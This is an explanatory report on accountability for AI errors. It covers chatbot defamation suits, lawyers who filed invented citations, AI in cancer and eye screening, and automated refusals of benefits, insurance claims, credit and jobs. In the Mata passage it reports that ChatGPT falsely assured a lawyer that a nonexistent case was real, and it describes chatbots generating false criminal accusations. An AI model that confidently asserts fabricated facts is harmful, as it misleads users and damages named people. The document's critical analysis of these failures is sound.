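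That test is hard to apply to AI, since a chatbot has no state of mind that a court can examine and no employee reads its answers in advance. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about the software's accuracy and had not believed the summary. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

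Plaintiffs can try to overcome that problem by telling the company about the falsehoods and waiting to see whether they recur. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, publicly complained to Google in 2023 about its chatbot Bard, and sent two notices to its legal department in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 later statements, including false claims that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that the statements were true.

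In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge reasoned that the notices might have reached the people at Google who could have corrected the problem, and that if those people did nothing, their inaction could be evidence of actual malice.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence looks much weaker. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements and that Google deliberately built in a political bias, but he bases both allegations on what the chatbot generated when he questioned it. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe software he called unreliable in the same lawsuit. Adams called the bias theory "sensational" but kept both allegations because at this stage Delaware requires only that a claim be possible. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta and dropped it, according to Claims Journal's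 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

James Keene, an author whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that AI Overviews allegedly described Keene as serving a life sentence for murder and cited Wikipedia as the source, though the Wikipedia article did not say this. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene amended the complaint to allege that false statements had continued until late September, long after Google knew of them.

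Wolf River's claim is different again because the company can point to lost customers. It says several people read a false statement, believed it and took their business elsewhere, whereas the one reader in Walters's case was not fooled.

### What disclaimers achieve

Companies commonly warn users that AI can make mistakes. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that, because of these warnings, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as conveying facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

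The evidence on trust does not support such a broad claim. If 44% of people who use chatbots trust the news they get from them, many ordinary users do take the answers as factual. Wolf River's former customers apparently did too. After the Munich ruling, Google told reporters that it invests heavily so that "the vast majority" of overviews are accurate, which gives people a reason to believe them.

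A confident tone can also undercut a warning. An answer that opens with "Yes" encourages readers to believe it, even if a disclaimer appears below. The error guide that the BBC and EBU published with their study lists an over-confident tone as a fault in its own right.

A more basic weakness is that the same warning appears on both good and bad answers. It may make readers more suspicious in general, but it does not help them work out which answer to check. A specific warning would be far more useful, such as a note that two sources disagree on a death toll or that the newest source is three weeks old.

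Disclaimers can still matter in individual cases. The journalist in *Walters* saw warnings and doubted the result, and it would be hard to argue that the false summary damaged Walters's reputation with someone who did not believe it. Adams declined to decide whether Google's disclaimers protect it from Starbuck's claim, because the court did not yet know what they said, how prominent they were or which users saw them. Those seem to be the right questions, because they concern what a particular reader saw and believed, which the existence of a disclaimer does not establish.

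### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers cannot rely on a disclaimer or blame a chatbot when they submit false information to a court. In 2023 a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim in New York, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. The brief cited several court decisions that did not exist. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered that it was.

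Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could find the decisions. Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using AI for assistance was not inherently improper, but that court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The lawyers he fined had worsened their position by continuing to defend the decisions after the court questioned them.

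Lawyers are also responsible for checking research that someone else has done. In a claim against Qatar National Bank that came before the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking it. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

Court filings have much stronger safeguards than ordinary AI answers. A named professional signs the document and can lose money or a career over it. The other side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and anyone with access to a legal database can check within minutes whether a cited case exists.

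Even so, courts have dealt with hundreds of similar filings since *Mata*. The threat of punishment does not make every lawyer check, perhaps because a polished brief looks finished and checking it uses up some of the time the software saved. The errors that come to light are also the easiest to catch. If a chatbot cites a real decision but misstates what the judge held, a database search will confirm only that the case exists, and someone has to read the judgment to find the error.

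## AI that reads medical scans

A radiologist who reports on a scan is a named professional who answers for mistakes. Hospitals can keep the radiologist and use AI to identify which scans need the most attention. Researchers in Sweden tested this arrangement in a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Some American clinics go further and use software to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image first.

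### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second reading finds fairly few extra cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. A second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

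The Swedish trial used AI to choose which scans got a second reader. Women in the comparison group had two radiologists and no AI. In the AI group, the process went like this:

1. Software called Transpara examined the mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two, and the second could see the first one's opinion.
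3. The radiologist, who knew the score, read the scan. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist then looked at marks the software had placed on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. For the riskiest 1% of scans, the instructions were to call her back unless the software had obviously raised a false alarm.

The software decided how much human attention each woman's scan received, and nobody had to approve that decision. It never cleared a woman or called one back. A radiologist who was reading a scan alone and was unsure could still refer it to a meeting of two colleagues.

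An interim analysis covered the first 80,000 women, about half of them in the AI group. It shows how well the scores sorted the scans:

| AI score | Scans | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 92% of scans had a single reader. Radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of the scans that scored 10 and in about one in 5,000 of those that scored 7 or less.

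Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's score before the radiologists had formed an opinion, which seems to invite automation bias. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The drawback is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, and the score gives that reader a reason not to expect it.

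### Results of the Swedish trial

Three measures matter most in judging a screening programme. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches. A false alarm is a callback for a woman who does not have cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so the researchers made them the trial's main outcome.

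The figures below combine detection results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with interval cancer rates from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers and false alarms are calculated from the papers' published figures.

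| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers, including those that appeared later:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

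Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms. In both groups, about 1.5% of the women without cancer got a false alarm.

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. The interim analysis, which found almost the same reduction, estimated that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have taken 4.6 months less to read the scans of the 40,000 women in the AI group.

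Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two without it for most scans, but not yet that AI prevents interval cancers.

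The improvement in sensitivity may also not benefit every woman diagnosed. Counting cancers found at screening and those that surfaced between screenings, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomly assigned groups of almost the same size should develop about the same number, so AI probably caught more than the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced between screenings. Many of the extra ones were presumably tumours that ordinary screening would have found a round or two later. Finding them early may help, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those would be overtreatment.

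The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. In situ cancers carry the greatest risk of overtreatment. But the number of lowest-grade ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase, and about half of the increase was in the highest grade. Screening also found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, most of them small. Later screening rounds should show whether finding these tumours early reduces the number of advanced ones found later.

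### Reading with no radiologist

A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it did not test whether software can read mammograms alone. Based on the interim figures, leaving the scans that scored 1 to 7 unread would have cut the number of readings in the AI group by about two-thirds, from 46,345 to roughly 15,900, but six of the 244 cancers would have been missed. A health service with a long queue of women waiting for a diagnosis might accept those missed cancers in return for fewer readings.

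However, radiologists used information unavailable to software that analyzes only the mammogram. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls happened because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI and radiologists on the same scans. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and the true figure was probably between 93% and 104%. One radiologist using AI found 4% more than two radiologists. These results make reading by AI alone look plausible, but this kind of comparison cannot show what would happen to women over several years if no radiologist read their scans.

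The main trial also used a single reading centre, one brand of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans alone.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were about the same. In Denmark, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

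### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, is a major cause of blindness among working-age adults. Regular screening prevents most of this vision loss, but many patients never see an eye specialist.

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had authorised IDx-DR, software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy in an ordinary doctor's surgery. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes with a specific camera, and the software gives a positive or negative result. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a positive result means that the software has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye professional. After a negative result, the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

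Digital Diagnostics, a company in Iowa, makes IDx-DR, which is now called LumineticsCore. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* describes the diagnosis as "made solely by the system without human oversight". The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the trial the FDA relied on, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The trial checked the software's results against specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. The software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could produce a result for about 96% of participants.

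In the trial, 23.8% of people had more than mild retinopathy. For every 1,000 similar patients with usable photographs, the results would be approximately:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: see an eye professional | 208 | 71 |
| Negative: return in 12 months | 30 | 691 |

An eye professional examines the people who test positive and can correct the 71 false alarms. The 30 people whose disease the AI missed go home without a doctor looking at their photographs. The next chance to detect it is the test a year later, if they come back.

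An audit could measure these mistakes. At the trial's error rate, a specialist who re-read 500 negative results would expect to find about 21 missed cases. Without such checks, a clinic can't easily tell whether the software works as well on its own patients as it did in the trial. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes a related criticism, that autonomous eye screening increases access but loses clinicians' continual feedback.

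Wider access may still make up for the cases the software misses. Suppose a specialist finds every case among the patients they examine, but only 60% of patients keep the appointment. The specialist would then find 60% of all cases, while software that tests everyone during a routine visit would find 87%. In ACCESS, a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, autonomous AI raised the share who completed screening to 100%.

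Breast screening in Sweden already reaches most women, and two skilled readers check each scan, so removing people from it is riskier than removing them from eye screening. Eye screening also suits autonomous software because the decision is simple. The software only decides whether a patient should see a specialist and does not choose a treatment.

### Whether doctors lose their unaided skill

Where doctors stay involved, the arrangement depends on them remaining good at the task. A study of colonoscopy in Poland raised doubts about whether they do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

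Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had been in the job for an average of 28 years.

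If AI caused that drop, the doctors had become worse at working without it within three months. There are several reasons for doubt:

- The study was observational. It is unclear whether chance alone determined which later patients had a colonoscopy without AI.
- The centres became much busier. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.
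- The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find.
- Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may simply have changed their habits.

The later group had a higher proportion of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences between the patients. But doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous type, at almost exactly the same rate in both periods.

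Romańczyk, a co-author of the study, said in Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* that the team did not know whether doctors saw less without AI or performed the examination differently. Another experiment found a possible mechanism. Doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for a box to appear.

A newer trial from Norway found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

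| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. But the experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one.

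The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In a reply to letters in the journal, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and two Polish co-authors describe the earlier study as hypothesis-generating.

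Even a temporary decline in how well doctors work without AI would matter for research. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If doctors in those trials alternated between working with and without AI, and did worse than usual without it, part of the eight-point gap would come from that decline rather than from a benefit of the software. Zhou considers this hard to establish without examining how each trial was set up.

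Hospitals can act before it is settled whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommends that they measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. This would cost little and would prepare doctors for system failures.

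### Updates to approved software

A trial tests one version of the software, but companies keep changing it. In the United States, a company generally needs new clearance from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future updates. The plan states what the company may change and how it must test each change, and updates that follow the plan need no new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale.

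Digital Diagnostics made a large change to the eye software by adapting it to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company funded a new study of this version at eight American primary care sites in 2023, and that the FDA advised on the design.

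Smaller updates can also affect patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of a mammography system, the version number used in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would read the scans for 6.5% of these cancers, down from 12.9%.

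The newer version was better mainly at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the scans from women who later developed an interval cancer, so the update did not help with cancers that radiologists had missed.

Regulators review the software, but a hospital or screening programme decides what to do with the scores. If an update gives more scans a 10, radiologists will have more work, and if it gives fewer, more women's scans will go without a second reader. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms to compare how new versions of the software score them. They also argue that any hospital using such a system needs to monitor its performance continuously.

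### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

In the Swedish trial, radiologists made the final decision on every scan. Lång and colleagues point out that this arrangement is a practical way to meet existing legal requirements, while the law on AI that reads scans without a radiologist remains uncertain.

Keeping a radiologist does not always settle who is liable for a missed cancer. Careful radiologists miss some cancers, so a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague. Suppose the software gives a woman's scan a low score of 3, and the only radiologist who reads it misses a tumour that was hard to see. The radiologist may have done nothing wrong. The woman could blame the hospital for using one reader or the software company for the low score, but she would probably have to show that a second reader would have found the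 tumour. That could be difficult, since second readers find only 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

Being held responsible for a decision can also make doctors defer to the software, even when they have doubts. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that a doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong would have to defend that choice.

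In autonomous eye screening, no doctor can be held responsible for reading the image. Digital Diagnostics' *Company Overview* states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as a contractual commitment and calls it exceptional. The arrangement is sensible because the company knows far more about the software's weaknesses than a family doctor does and can spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers.

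A promise about the algorithm's performance may not cover other failures, such as a clinic never arranging the appointment after a positive result. A patient also has to discover a mistake before anyone can compensate them for it. Retinopathy can develop after an accurate test, so someone who loses sight two years after a negative result would need to obtain the original photographs and have a specialist grade them to find out whether the result was wrong.

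## Automated decisions on benefits, insurance claims, credit and jobs

A wrong refusal of a benefit, insurance claim, loan or job may never come to light, whereas a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually. This is because someone wrongly refused gets the same short letter as someone correctly refused. The organisation that sends the letter also often saves money when nobody objects.

### From a score to a decision

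Software usually gives each applicant or claim a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default, or applies a fixed rule. People at the organisation choose the thresholds for acting on these scores. A bank might approve everyone whose default risk is below 5%, refuse everyone above 12% and send the rest to a loan officer. The choice of thresholds can matter more than any later review. Lowering the refusal threshold from 12% to 10% might add thousands of refusals without a loan officer reviewing any of them.

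Many organisations also require an employee to approve each refusal. How much this protects people depends heavily on how long the employee has. Suppose that an insurer's software flags 6,000 claims a day for refusal, and that ten reviewers each work seven hours. Each reviewer gets 600 claims, so the time for each is

(7 × 3,600) ÷ 600 = 42 seconds

That is long enough to read the software's reason for flagging the claim, but not the patient's file. The insurer would need about 143 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each claim. With one reviewer, each claim would get about four seconds, and the insurer could still truthfully say that a person had approved every refusal.

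### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule rather than AI, but it is one of the best-documented failures of automated government decisions. The welfare agency used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the average with what the person had declared each fortnight.

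Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The total of A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the false debt is

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

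The method works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work standard hours, and that the method is especially prone to error for students because the academic year does not match the tax year. The commission's head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

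Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves. Under the scheme, people on benefits had to prove that they did not owe the money. Some needed years-old payslips because the agency pursued alleged overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Others could not respond because of disability or distress, and the agency sent some debts to private collectors, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

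People could appeal, and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the government kept using the method for everyone else until November 2019. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a senior official intentionally misled that investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The Commission also found that a second official had misled another department during the preparation of a Cabinet submission in 2015. It did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

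The Federal Court found Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. In 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in further compensation.

Having an official approve every debt might not have helped if the official had checked only that the average was calculated correctly. The scheme needed evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight, and managers who would act when a tribunal found that evidence missing.

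### Denials at US health insurers

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match the test or treatment, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the software only matched codes, did not use AI and dealt with care that patients had already received. This is a fair answer to the charge that the system withheld treatment, but it does not explain how a doctor could judge a claim in about a second.

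A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns software that influences decisions less directly. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the government insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. They allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to cut off their care.

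UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it, and that they pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. But by the company's own account, coordinators use the software to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage.

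The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over records going back to 2017, but not the software's code or data. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, because a new contractor took over the reviews at the same time.

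The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about this care. These records may be more informative than the code. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction. If that is true, a coordinator who disagreed with the prediction had a personal reason not to say so.

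The case has not reached trial. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the patients argue that UnitedHealth's conduct caused them to overpay for their insurance.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began testing AI-assisted approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as epidural injections for back pain.

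Private contractors handle the requests. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer tuned its AI to find specific information in the records that doctors submit, according to a presentation published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026). A clinician must review every refusal.

In Texas the clinicians seem to make a real difference. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians had reviewed the rest. Of every 38 requests that did not pass initially, physicians therefore approved

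84 − 62 = 22, or about 58%

That is hardly rubber-stamping, but some of those requests may only have needed a missing document, so the figure does not show how often the software was wrong.

Records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the government show worse results in other states. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although contractors are supposed to reply within 72 hours. Some requests that should have been refused were probably approved, since Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

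CMS noticed many of these problems early. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes warning letters that the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. One contractor had 459 decisions waiting, some of them 23 days old, and another had sent no decision letters at all. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish whether patients lost care they needed, but delays cause hardship too. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection.

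The payment system is a more lasting concern. Contractors receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. They earn nothing from refusals that are overturned, according to CMS's *WISeR payment methodology*, and EFF found that a poor quality score reduces their payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 100 requests, loses 20 of them on appeal or resubmission and takes the full 10% penalty. It would still collect

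0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

of what it would have earned from 100 correct refusals, whereas approving those requests would have earned it nothing. CMS can also expel contractors that are often wrong, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the website of Warren County, New Jersey. Whether that threat outweighs the incentive depends on how thoroughly the agency audits refusals that nobody has challenged.

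In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to end the pilot. The temporary funding law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Appeal figures are often the only public evidence of how accurate an insurer's refusals are, and they are easy to misread. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for prior approval, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they appealed:

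3.2 million × 0.117 × 0.817 ≈ 306,000

Insurers therefore reversed nearly 10% of all their refusals. About 2.8 million refusals were never appealed, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong. The share was probably below the 81.7% reversed on appeal, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But even if these refusals were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, about 580,000 would have been wrong, nearly twice as many as insurers reversed.

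People also often mistake the reversal rate on appeal for the error rate across all refusals. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but they base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, which is weak evidence about the refusals nobody appealed. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends better records the second time, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence then available.

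Appealing is especially hard under WISeR. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, according to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste*, but DLA Piper (2026) explains that they can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim. Even a clinic that is confident of winning therefore risks not being paid. In June 2026, members of Congress asked CMS for the pilot's appeal and reversal rates in a letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026).

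Having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals would give a much better estimate, as it would for negative results in eye screening. Sampling approvals too would catch mistakes in patients' favour.

### SCHUFA and the credit score

An appeal is of little use if nobody can explain the decision. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because SCHUFA had produced it.

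In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost every case. SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced the score, therefore had to comply with the EU's restrictions on automated decisions, even though a bank sent the refusal.

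Under the ruling, the legal position depends on what lenders actually do with a score. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several, and regularly lends to people with poor scores, is probably in a different legal position from a bank that follows it almost every time. The court did not set a percentage that separates the two.

A second judgment, in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of which personal data the system had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, and companies cannot automatically refuse to explain by calling the method a trade secret. An authority or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

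### Mobley v. Workday

A job applicant often knows even less than a borrower. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

The main claims concern disparate impact, which occurs when a hiring practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Suppose software passes 300 of every 1,000 younger applicants to a recruiter but 200 of every 1,000 over 40. The older applicants get through two-thirds as often, but a rejected applicant can't see this from a single result. Detecting the pattern requires bulk data, which employers and the software company hold.

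Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join the age discrimination claim as a group. The plaintiffs had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Lin considered differences in applicants' qualifications immaterial at that stage because their shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

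President Trump had ordered federal agencies three weeks earlier to stop relying on disparate impact when enforcing civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. That leaves more of this enforcement to private lawsuits like Mobley's.

Workday has since lost several more rulings. It argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have held the same. Lin disagreed, according to HR Dive, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June she also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a company like Workday can be directly liable for its own part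 in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". It also said that two companies had built the three features at issue with different training data, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them.

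This is probably Workday's best argument, because applicants who went through different software may not all have the same complaint. But the company says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products. A flaw in such widely used software could get the same person rejected repeatedly, whereas a prejudiced manager affects applicants to only one employer. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

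### What automation does well

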